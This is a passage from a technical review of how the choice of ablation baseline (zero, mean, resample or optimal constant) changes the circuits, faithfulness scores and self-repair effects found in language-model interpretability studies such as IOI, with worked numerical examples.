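The later neuron works the same way throughout, but zeroing makes it appear to repair the damage on true statements and worsen it on false ones. Real responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the +1.0 is probably too high.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on IOI by swapping the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between prompts with the names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, with a negative slope. Head 10.7, the negative name mover, had a slope of −0.886, about two thirds of the sum of all ten slopes. The steepest slope for a backup head was −0.127, and two backups, 10.1 and 10.6, did not respond measurably.

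Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases a coupling that exists before any ablation. This is convincing for 10.7 but less so for the backups. A head that contributes 0 at a dose of +1 and 0.4 at a dose of 0 also follows a straight line, yet it does nothing for the answer until the name movers weaken. Such a head responds gradually, but it still fits the ordinary meaning of a backup. The experiment also left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated all three. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with no coupling in the intact model could still switch on under ablation.

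Other evidence suggests that backup heads have a use even when nothing is ablated. Rushing and Nanda saw them copy names in more general text, outside the IOI task. When they gave these heads the state that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names on IOI prompts too. One explanation is that the name movers' output normally signals to later heads that the name has already been copied.

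*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. It compared ablating these heads completely with removing their contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but not after the narrower one, so they probably respond to changes that reach them through other components rather than directly to the missing contribution. Heads that suppress copying did so less after the narrower ablation, as expected if removing the retrieval heads' contribution leaves them less to oppose.

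Another way to separate the two explanations is to disturb the network as much as an ablation does, without removing the component's contribution. If any large disturbance triggers compensation, a random one should cause as much of it as an ablation does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ran this control on an image model, using random changes that matched the ablation in size and position. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. This counts against the idea that compensation is a general reaction to damage, at least in that model.

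A similar control for language models would hold normalisation fixed and compare how the same later heads respond to zero, mean and resample ablation and to random vectors of matching size. Wang and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda each measured the response of later components under only one baseline, so we cannot tell from their results how much of that response would remain under another.

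## How the baseline changes which circuit is found and how it scores

Testing a circuit means ablating almost all of the rest of the model at once, so small errors from many components can add up to a large one. The baseline also affects which circuit a researcher finds, because search methods keep or discard parts of the model based on the measured or estimated effect of ablating them. Miller and colleagues examined both problems by re-testing three published circuits under different conditions and searching for circuits in tiny models whose inner workings are fully known.

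### Six choices in a circuit test

Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads and MLP blocks, a head's separate inputs, neurons, or learned features |
| Unit of ablation | A component's whole output, one connection, or one path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled value, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
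| Direction | Ablate during a run on the normal prompt, or restore normal values during a run on a donor prompt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The unit of ablation makes a large difference in practice. Replacing a component's output affects every later component, whereas ablating one connection changes the input to only one of them. Ablating a path is narrower still, changing only the information that takes one route from input to output.

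Testing paths quickly becomes impractical. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths across the model's 12 layers, or about $10^{17}$. Miller and colleagues therefore tested only components and connections.

The last two choices combine into four tests, each with its own criterion for success:

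| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Normal | Ablate everything else | Performance stays normal |
| Donor | Restore the circuit | Performance returns |
| Donor | Restore everything else | Performance stays poor |

Both the second and third tests measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but the third is easier to pass. Restoring a head's normal output during a donor run also sends that output to later components outside the circuit, which may help produce the answer. The second test prevents this by ablating everything outside the circuit.

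Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. For instance, the original IOI test replaced whole heads with averages and treated token positions separately. ACDC, an automated search method, replaces single connections with values from a donor prompt at every position. The same faithfulness score, such as 87%, can therefore describe quite different results in different studies.

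### How far the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads recovered 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit and changed the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resample from three-name prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
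| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The drop from resampling was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads ($p = 0.00001$) but not when they ablated connections.

The effects of resampling and of the size of the averaging set are probably related. An average over one other prompt is the same as a resampled value, so a small averaging set should give a score between those for resampling and the true mean, and the score should rise as the set grows. Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts for each sentence template, so their averages still contained traces of particular names.

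Normalisation may be one reason why resampling lowers the score. The donor prompts mostly contain names that don't appear in the prompt under test, so on average their activations should not raise "Mary" over "John" or the reverse. But resampling leaves a longer residual stream vector than averaging does, so normalisation shrinks the circuit's lead for the right name more.

The difference between heads and connections arises because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by keeping the heads. Keeping 26 heads also keeps every connection between them, including those outside the proposed circuit. Cutting those extra connections raised the score, so they probably weaken the intact model's preference for the right name.

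When the test ablated connections and treated each position separately, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because that version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. A score of 130% is no better than one of 70%, because it means the circuit lacks something that normally reduces the preference for the right name.

The order of averaging matters because the intact model has a small logit difference on some prompts. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt from the same outputs gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

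If the intact model's logit difference is close to zero, the percentage can become enormous. For example, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000% on a prompt where the intact model has 0.01. Miller and colleagues saw a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands, which are due more to the small denominator than to the circuit.

The spread among ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and prompts that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John") scored consistently higher than those that mention it second. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting it on some prompts and falling short on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

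They also suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit if they had used a different test. This is plausible, since researchers stop adding heads once the score looks good enough, but nobody repeated the manual search to check. The experiments do show that the 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

### Two other published circuits

The second circuit is in a four-layer attention-only model. The model completes the documentation of a Python function. If the function takes the parameters `file`, `run` and `client`, and the text has already described the first two, the next word should be `client`. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the right name has the highest logit.

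The researchers who found this circuit tested it by resampling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit scored much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The original researchers might therefore have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had mean-ablated them.

Treating token positions separately produced low scores here, the opposite of its effect on IOI. The heads apparently contribute substantially to the task at positions that the published description omits. Researchers therefore can't correct for the choice of positions by assuming that one option always inflates the score.

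The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. A typical prompt gives one example, "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then asks about Phil Simms, a football player. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct sport ranks above the other two options, out of football, baseball and basketball. The circuit's score fell to zero when resample ablation replaced mean ablation.

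When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it scored roughly 33%, the rate expected from random guessing. When they resampled the whole model, it scored 0%, because every donor prompt was about a player of a different sport. Random donors from a balanced set would have supplied the right sport a third of the time, raising the score to 33%. The 0% therefore depends on how the prompts were paired as well as on resampling.

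A circuit can contain the right information and still score zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit adds 2 to the logit of "football". Under mean ablation, the rest of the model adds 1 to all three sports, and "football" wins by 2. Under resampling from a prompt about Babe Ruth, the rest of the model adds 3 to "baseball" and nothing to the other two, so "baseball" wins by 1. The circuit makes the same contribution in both cases, but under resampling it has to outweigh the 3 added to a wrong answer.

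This is a harder test than mean ablation, and whether it is fair depends on the claim being tested. The researchers who found the sports circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and did not claim to have found everything needed to produce the answer, so Miller and colleagues say that the zero does not refute them.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so a disagreement between two tests is hard to settle. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Conmy and colleagues (2023) used two such models to evaluate ACDC, and Miller and colleagues re-examined the results.

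One of the models reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one head each, but uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's head.

The question is whether the direct connection from the input to that head belongs in the circuit. The head uses this connection only to get the encoding of each character's position, presumably to tell which characters come earlier. Position 3, for example, has the same encoding in every string.

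Resampling therefore changes nothing that the head uses. If the donor is z, w, w, y, x, the connection still supplies the encodings of positions 1 to 5, so the outputs stay correct. Zeroing removes the encodings. If the head then gave equal attention to all five characters, it would output 0.4 at every position, which is correct only at the last one. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling.

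Mean ablation could give either result, depending on how the mean is taken. A separate mean for each position preserves the encodings perfectly. A single mean over all positions would give every character the same encoding, so the head could no longer distinguish positions, much as if the connection were zeroed.

Conmy and colleagues took the circuit needed under zero ablation as the right answer. But all three search methods that they evaluated use resampling or approximate it:

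- ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time and leaving it out for good if the effect is below a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask over the components by gradient descent. It tries to ablate as many as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the intact model low.
- Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component.

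None of the three fully recovered the circuit assumed to be correct. A method that relies on resampling cannot detect that the position connection matters, so it scores lower for leaving out a connection that is unnecessary by its own test.

Miller and colleagues then used the circuit needed under resampling as the reference circuit for scoring the methods. All three recovered it perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses a sequence. For ACDC, changing the reference circuit was enough to explain the improvement. The other two methods also needed a second correction, because they had ranked components while the reference circuit was a list of connections. Two components can both matter even if the connection between them does not, so a ranking of components may not be enough to rank the connections correctly.

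A perfect score here is partly a matter of definition, because a connection belongs to the new right answer if resampling it changes the output, and ACDC checks exactly that. The result shows that the three methods search well, but it can't show that resampling identifies the better circuit, and Miller and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their view, researchers have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task, and the prompts alone don't determine that.

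The same mismatch can affect trained models. Developers often evaluate a new search method by how much of a published circuit it recovers. If the researchers who found that circuit used a different baseline, a low score may reflect that difference rather than a weakness in the search.

### The baseline inside gradient-based search

Most recent searches estimate the effects of ablations from gradients, as attribution patching does. Li and Subramani give the formula for one common version, edge attribution patching. In the notation used earlier, with $A(x)$ as the component's normal output, $a$ as the replacement and $Y$ as the measured output, the estimated effect is

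$$\text{score} = \big(a - A(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}$$

The gradient measures how much $Y$ changes per unit of change in the component, and the difference in brackets is the size of the change. In the standard version, $a$ comes from a matched donor prompt, but it can also be zero or a mean. Choosing $a$ is therefore a choice of baseline, even though nothing in the model is ablated.

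That choice can decide which component a search keeps. The following two components are constructed, and each outputs a single number:

| | Steady component | Varying component |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 10 | 1 |
| Mean output | 10 | 0 |
| Donor's output | 10 | −1 |
| Gradient | 0.3 | 1 |
| Score with zero | −3 | −1 |
| Score with the mean | 0 | −1 |
| Score with the donor | 0 | −2 |

A search that keeps one component would keep the steady one with a zero baseline and the varying one with a mean or resample baseline. With either of those two baselines, a component that has the same output on every prompt scores exactly zero, however large its gradient. The same thing happened to the position connection in the compiled model, although this method never runs an ablation.

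Li and Subramani searched for circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, using each feature's activation on a second prompt as the baseline. Of the 425,984 features, only about 10,700 to 31,100 had a nonzero score on any one example. Most of the rest were presumably off for both prompts, and would have scored zero with a baseline of zero too. A feature that was equally active on both prompts also scored zero, but it could have entered the circuit under a different baseline.

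The simple formula fails where the response has levelled off. Suppose the measured output rises one-for-one with the component's value up to 1 and then stays flat. If the normal value is 3 and the donor's value is 0, the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is also zero, even though the swap would lower the output by 1.

EAP-IG, the version that Li and Subramani used, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several inputs on a straight line between the donor prompt and the normal one. They used five inputs. If the component's value changes evenly along that line, its values in the example are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying that by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −1.2, much closer to the true −1.

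The baseline now affects the score through both the size of the change and the region where the method measures gradients. If the replacement value in the same example were 2 instead of 0, the whole line would lie in the flat region. The score would correctly be zero, because moving from 3 to 2 has no effect.

Two gradient methods can also find different circuits from the same pairs of prompts. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP (relevance patching), which computes its gradient on the donor prompt and so estimates the effect of restoring a component. RelP also modifies the gradient rules, for example by treating attention patterns as fixed. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either.

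For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the method made more difference than the task. The two methods differ in both the direction of the test and the use of modified gradients, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Overlap is not a very stable measure either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but far less when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. They did not vary the baseline, but the same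 problem affects comparisons between circuits found under two baselines. Anyone making such a comparison would first need to know how much two circuits differ when the baseline is the same.

### Circuit size under zero and mean ablation

If zero ablation does more damage per component, a search that uses it should have to keep more components. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo tested this in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), while trying to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for a single task. Their main example is completing acronyms, such as predicting the "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

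Their search resembles ACDC but removes whole heads and MLP blocks. It starts at the last layer, ablates one component at a time, and measures how much each ablation increases the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the intact model. If the increase is below a threshold, the component stays ablated while the search tests the remaining ones.

At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to zeros being more likely to push later components off-distribution. The linear formulas predict the same result without that effect, because the extra $m^2$ term under zero ablation puts more components above any given threshold.

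Mean ablation also did better at equal accuracy, which is a fairer comparison than equal thresholds because the same threshold may permit different amounts of total damage. With zero ablation, the search could remove up to about 20% of the parameters before accuracy dropped rapidly to zero, and repeated runs at the same threshold gave inconsistent results. With mean ablation, one pruned model was 33% smaller and had perfect accuracy on the validation prompts with just two attention heads and all of the MLP blocks. Another was 66% smaller, with three heads and six MLP blocks, and was right 83.6% of the time. The parameter percentages exclude the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

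Part of mean ablation's advantage is that it leaves a removed component's average output in the residual stream as a fixed bias vector, whereas zero ablation leaves nothing. In GPT-2 small, this replaces a head's nearly 200,000 weights with a vector of 768 numbers, which works very well for an engineer who wants a compact model. But a researcher who wants to know what the model needs has to count the averages too, because the two heads are enough only in combination with the averages of the 142 heads that the search removed.

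The pruned models also contained only some of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. With the MLP blocks kept, the search found 57% of the known heads for IOI, 37.5% for predicting a later year, and 20% for acronyms. It included at most 6% of the other heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads looked important under a different ablation, such as resampling, and that an average can substitute for them. They also mention other possible causes, including that some heads contributed very little.

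In the weight-sparse models described earlier, however, Drori found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation for the same loss. This may differ from García-Carrasco and colleagues' result because the two searches had different goals, though the models and tasks differed as well. García-Carrasco and colleagues compared the pruned model's predictions with the intact model's, so any disturbance counted against removing a component. Drori searched for any combination of components that reached a low loss on the task, so a disturbance could count in favor of a removal if it happened to lower the loss.

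Li and Janson's trained constants lowered the loss of IOI circuits even further at a fixed number of connections. Circuit size therefore also means little without a stated baseline.

### Where the baselines agree

In some experiments the choice of baseline makes no visible difference. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-9B learns an unusual rule from examples. The prompt lists sums that are all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asks for 3+3. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer, 7, on 86% of prompts.

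Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to six attention heads. They replaced each head's output with its output on a matched prompt with ordinary addition examples ("1+1=2"). The model's off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Zero and mean ablation of the original six heads also gave 0% and 100%.

The three baselines agree because none of them contains the "+1" signal under study. The donor prompt and the 100 prompts used to compute the means all follow the ordinary rule, and zeros contain no rule. If Ye and colleagues had averaged over off-by-one prompts instead, the means might have preserved part of the signal, since every such prompt contains it. The baselines might therefore not agree under a different reference distribution.

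Accuracy is also too coarse to reveal a modest difference between baselines here. In a separate test of the whole circuit, the intact model's logit for the off-by-one answer was on average only 1.26 higher than its logit for the ordinary answer. When the examples were ordinary sums, the ordinary answer's logit was 7.17 higher. The gap between the two conditions is 8.43, so an ablation that undoes 15% of it makes the two logits equal. One baseline could remove twice as much of the signal as another and still give the same 0% and 100%.

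That test of the whole circuit also shows how much a score depends on which behaviour is set as 0%. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model favoured the ordinary answer by 0.56 logits on average. Ye and colleagues set the intact model's behaviour on ordinary sums as 0% and its behaviour on off-by-one sums as 100%. The circuit recovers 6.61 of the 8.43 logits between them, so it scores as 78.4% faithful even though it favours the wrong answer on average. The formula used for IOI would give −44%. Adding six more heads raised the score on Ye and colleagues' scale to 89%, which corresponds to roughly 26% under the IOI formula.

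Li and Subramani found agreement more broadly when they repeated their circuit tests with means in place of zeros, on all six tasks and in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They computed the means over the donor prompts of the task under test, separately for each token position.

The table gives averages over all models and tasks. Necessity is their comparison with random sets of the same size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy, and the specificity gap is their comparison with other tasks' circuits, in percentage points:

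| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. The accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks. The correlation was lower for neurons, at 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP.

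The baseline affected some individual results more than the averages suggest. For the neurons that RelP found in the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. In the base version, the specificity gap of EAP-IG's neurons rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points with the switch from zero to mean ablation.

The specificity gaps are probably wider under mean ablation because the means come from donor prompts for the task being tested. Replacing another task's neurons with these means preserves any constant output the tested task needs from them. Ablating the wrong circuit therefore does less harm, which makes the effect of ablating the right one more distinct.

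Results for heads and MLP blocks agree closely across baselines partly because these circuits contain so much of the model. The EAP-IG circuit for a typical addition problem in Gemma-2-2B includes about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Fixing nearly every MLP block at a constant is likely to make the model fail at arithmetic, whatever the constant is. Results are more likely to differ between baselines for a single head with a moderate effect, as they did for L12H3.

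Li and Subramani changed the baseline only when testing their circuits. They found every circuit with scores based on matched donors, so the zero and mean results are for the same sets of components. Their experiments show that the conclusion about a given circuit can be robust to the baseline, but they don't show whether a search that scored components using zeros or means would have selected the same ones.

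## Choosing a baseline for a given question

A circuit's score, size and contents can all change with the baseline, so an experimenter needs a reason for choosing one. Researchers have defended different choices, partly because they want to answer different questions.

### The positions

A commenter on the blog version of Miller and colleagues' paper argued that any question asked clearly enough has a correct ablation. For example, someone who asks how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros. The commenter also proposed "pessimal" ablation for questions about worst-case behaviour, presumably meaning the replacement that does the most harm. The allowed values would need a limit, since a large enough number can break any model. One natural limit is the set of values the component takes on real inputs.

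Miller and colleagues write that "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For IOI, they recommend mean ablation when the context already calls for a name, and zero ablation when the circuit should include the part of the model that determines whether the output is a name. They also think that the description of a circuit settles some choices. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections, and those who specify token positions should ablate by position. For the remaining choices, they say, there is often no clearly correct method.

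These two views are close, as Miller and colleagues said in their reply. A question permits only one baseline only if it specifies which facts the replacement should preserve and which it should remove. "Does this head matter for IOI?" doesn't specify that, and a researcher who adds those details also defines the task.

Li and Janson instead derive a single baseline from the question of how well the model could have done without the component. They make four demands on an ablation:

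1. It should measure performance on the task against the intact model's predictions.
2. It should change only the component's value.
3. The replacement should contain no information about the input.
4. Among replacements that meet the first three demands, it should use the one that does the least harm.

Zero ablation, mean ablation, and resample ablation with an independent donor can all meet the first three demands, so only the fourth distinguishes the optimal constant from them. The optimal constant suits questions about lost information but not questions about how the model normally works, because the least harmful constant can activate an unused mechanism.

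Heimersheim and Nanda take a fourth position: "In most situations, use activation patching instead of ablations." They use "activation patching" to mean copying values from a run on another prompt, normally a matched one. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component could prevent this completion by removing information about the sentence's language, the landmark's identity or the fact that the sentence is about a location. A matched prompt can change just one of these. "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language, and "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark. An experimenter can find the components that determine which attribute the model recalls by patching between two prompts about the Colosseum, one that elicits its city and one that elicits its country.

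Heimersheim and Nanda also describe how this precision can cause the test to miss relevant components. Swapping values between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot detect a component that signals that the answer is a country, because both prompts need that signal.

Li and Janson object that researchers must invent a new way to build donors for each task, and that deciding which information to remove is subjective. Most tasks studied so far are toy tasks for which matched pairs are easy to write. It is hard to say what the matched prompt would be for a general ability such as writing coherent text.

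Zhang and Nanda worry that ablations in general, like Gaussian noise, can put a network into unfamiliar internal states, and they recommend matched prompts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites them for the claim that resample ablation stands out because it changes the data distribution little. Their experiments compared matched prompts only with noise, so as a comparison with zero and mean ablation, the claim rests on the argument that matched prompts produce ordinary activations.

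Matched prompts are now common enough that *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, presents them as the basic patching experiment. It copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt. An unchanged output does not show that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* claims it does. For example, restoring only one of an AND gate's two missing inputs leaves its output unchanged, even though that input carries part of the information.

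Li and Janson want to measure how much worse the model performs without a component, while Heimersheim and Nanda want to find where the model processes a particular difference between prompts. An experimenter can follow both recommendations for these different purposes.

### Is the mean only a cheap substitute for resampling?

The same commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller and colleagues replied that resampling from one donor takes no more compute than mean ablation, but pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, which is a reason to prefer the mean.

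The commenter then explained that the comparison was with a more expensive procedure, which runs the model with many donors and averages the results. Let $f(x,a)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ with the ablated components set to $a$. The three procedures are:

- Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[a])$.
- Resampling from a single donor computes $f(x,a)$ for one value of $a$.
- Averaging over donors computes $\mathbb{E}[f(x,a)]$.

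On this view, zero and mean ablation are both estimates of resample ablation that take less compute. With 100 donors, resample ablation needs 100 ablated runs for every prompt, while mean ablation needs only one once the experimenter has computed the mean.

If the output is a linear function of $a$, mean ablation gives the same output as averaging the outputs over donors. Under squared error, both have a gap of $w^2v$. The resampling gap of $2w^2v$ derived earlier is larger because it is an average of the losses for individual donors. Averaging the outputs before computing the loss lets the donors' random errors cancel.

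The mean is a less accurate substitute when the output is a probability. In the earlier constructed example, where one answer is right on 90% of prompts, mean ablation had a gap of 0.37. Averaging the probabilities over all donors gives the common answer a probability of $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.892$, which matches the output under the optimal constant and has the same gap of 0.29. If later layers use only the square of a value that is always +1 or −1, the component gives them no information. Averaging over donors correctly shows no effect in this case, while mean ablation still shows one.

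Miller and colleagues preferred the mean because resampling can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. This is a problem with a single donor, but with many donors the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. The same effect may explain why they found that the IOI circuit scores better when the averaging set is larger. They suggest that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many only removes information. An averaging set of about four prompts was enough to reproduce the published score of 87%.

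Averaging over donors also has a drawback, because no single run of the ablated model produces the averaged output. That output is the best guess of someone who knows how the model responds to every possible donor. To study how later components react, an experimenter still has to choose a replacement value and run the model with it.

### Does the circuit with the better score behave better?

Researchers often choose between candidate circuits by their faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the higher-scoring of two equal-sized circuits is also better at reproducing the model's answers on prompts not used for scoring.

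They started from published circuits for four tasks: IOI, predicting a later year ("Greater-Than"), completing Python documentation and completing acronyms. They made alternatives by replacing some of a circuit's connections with the same number from outside it or, for acronyms, by exchanging whole heads. The changes ranged from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. The IOI circuit has 963 connections, and its 180 altered versions form about 16,000 pairs. No search algorithm chose these candidates, so a wrong ranking must come from the scoring.

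Geng and colleagues replaced the values on all connections outside each circuit with resampled values, means or zeros, and scored the circuit on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its output and the intact model's. They then measured behaviour on 100 different prompts as the percentage of answers that matched the intact model's. For Greater-Than, they counted how often the circuit gave a later year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better score behaves worse.

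The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among the altered circuits. The number in brackets is the average difference in behaviour within those pairs, in percentage points:

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Python documentation | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
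| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, choosing the circuit that scored better under zero ablation was no more reliable than choosing at random. Some circuits may score well under zero ablation because they keep connections that supply constants the model needs, even if they do the task worse. On IOI, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation, but its errors were smaller. Multiplying the error rate by the average size of an error gives an expected loss per pair of 1.5 points for mean ablation and 2.9 for zero ablation.

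Resampling looks much better than zero or mean ablation in Geng and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment favours it. A circuit cannot run without some value on the connections outside it, so measuring its behaviour also requires a baseline, and they used resampling for that. The resampling score and the measure of behaviour therefore disturb each circuit in the same kind of way, while the zero and mean scores disturb it differently. If they had measured behaviour with zeros outside the circuit, the zero score would probably have agreed with it more often. The experiment shows that changing the baseline can reverse which of two circuits looks better, but not that resampling identifies the circuit closer to the model's real mechanism.

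Even under resampling, the circuit with the better score sometimes has fewer matching answers. Some of this is probably noise, since with three donors for each of 100 test prompts, one percentage point is only three runs out of 300, and that was the median difference in the pairs that resampling misranked. KL divergence and answer matching also measure different things, because a small change in probabilities can flip a nearly tied answer. Across the four tasks, the better-scoring circuit's match rate was lower by at least five percentage points in 0.7% of pairs under resampling, 5.9% under mean ablation and 21% under zero ablation.

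Geng and colleagues repeated the test on circuits found by four automated search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG. The scores misranked 18.0% of pairs with resample ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. With resample ablation, the circuits in a misranked pair differed in behaviour by only one or two points on average, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

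To find out why the rankings go wrong, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections outside the two circuits. They restored the selected connections to their values from the intact model on the same prompt, and left the replacement values on the rest. They counted a success only if the selection also reversed the ranking on the separate test prompts. They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

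These results support the explanation that replacement values disturb the circuit's own components, and disturb some circuits more than others. They support it for values from real prompts too, since 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling also reversed. But with 50 attempts per pair, some selections might reverse almost any close ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored values may supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself, so they do not propose restoration as a new scoring method.

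### One head and four questions

A hypothetical attention head shows how the choice of baseline depends on the question. The head runs on IOI prompts that use only the names "Mary" and "John", each the right answer half the time. The only possible continuations are the right name, the wrong name and "the". On every prompt, the head adds 3 to each name's logit, which signals that a name comes next, and another 2 to the right name's logit. The rest of the model adds 1.5 to the right name, nothing to the wrong one and 2 to "the". Ablating the head doesn't change what later components output.

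| Replacement | Head adds to right name | Head adds to wrong name | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Donor with the names exchanged | 3 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 4.83 | 4.83 | 1.5 | 0.11 |

Zero ablation suits the question of whether the head matters at all. The gap of 0.90 shows that it does, and the probability of "the" rises from 1% to 57%. Most of the damage comes from losing the constant signal that a name comes next, so the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the head matters because it picks the right name. The experimenter can't see this from the logit difference, which is 1.5 under both zero and mean ablation. In a real model, the constant might have nothing to do with the task, as when a head copies a vector from an attention sink. A small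 gap can also mislead if backup heads make up for the loss.

Replacing the head's output with its mean over these prompts tests whether the head's variation matters. The mean keeps the constant signal but removes the preference for one name, and the resulting gap is 0.12. Resampling from the same prompts also tests this. Half the donors have the same answer and change nothing, while the other half swap the names, so the average gap is 0.41. Both results depend on the reference prompts. If "Mary" were the right answer on every prompt, the head's mean would equal its normal output and the gap would be zero, even though the head still picks out "Mary". If the mean came from ordinary text, where a name rarely comes next, it would lack most of the constant signal and the gap would be close to that of zero ablation.

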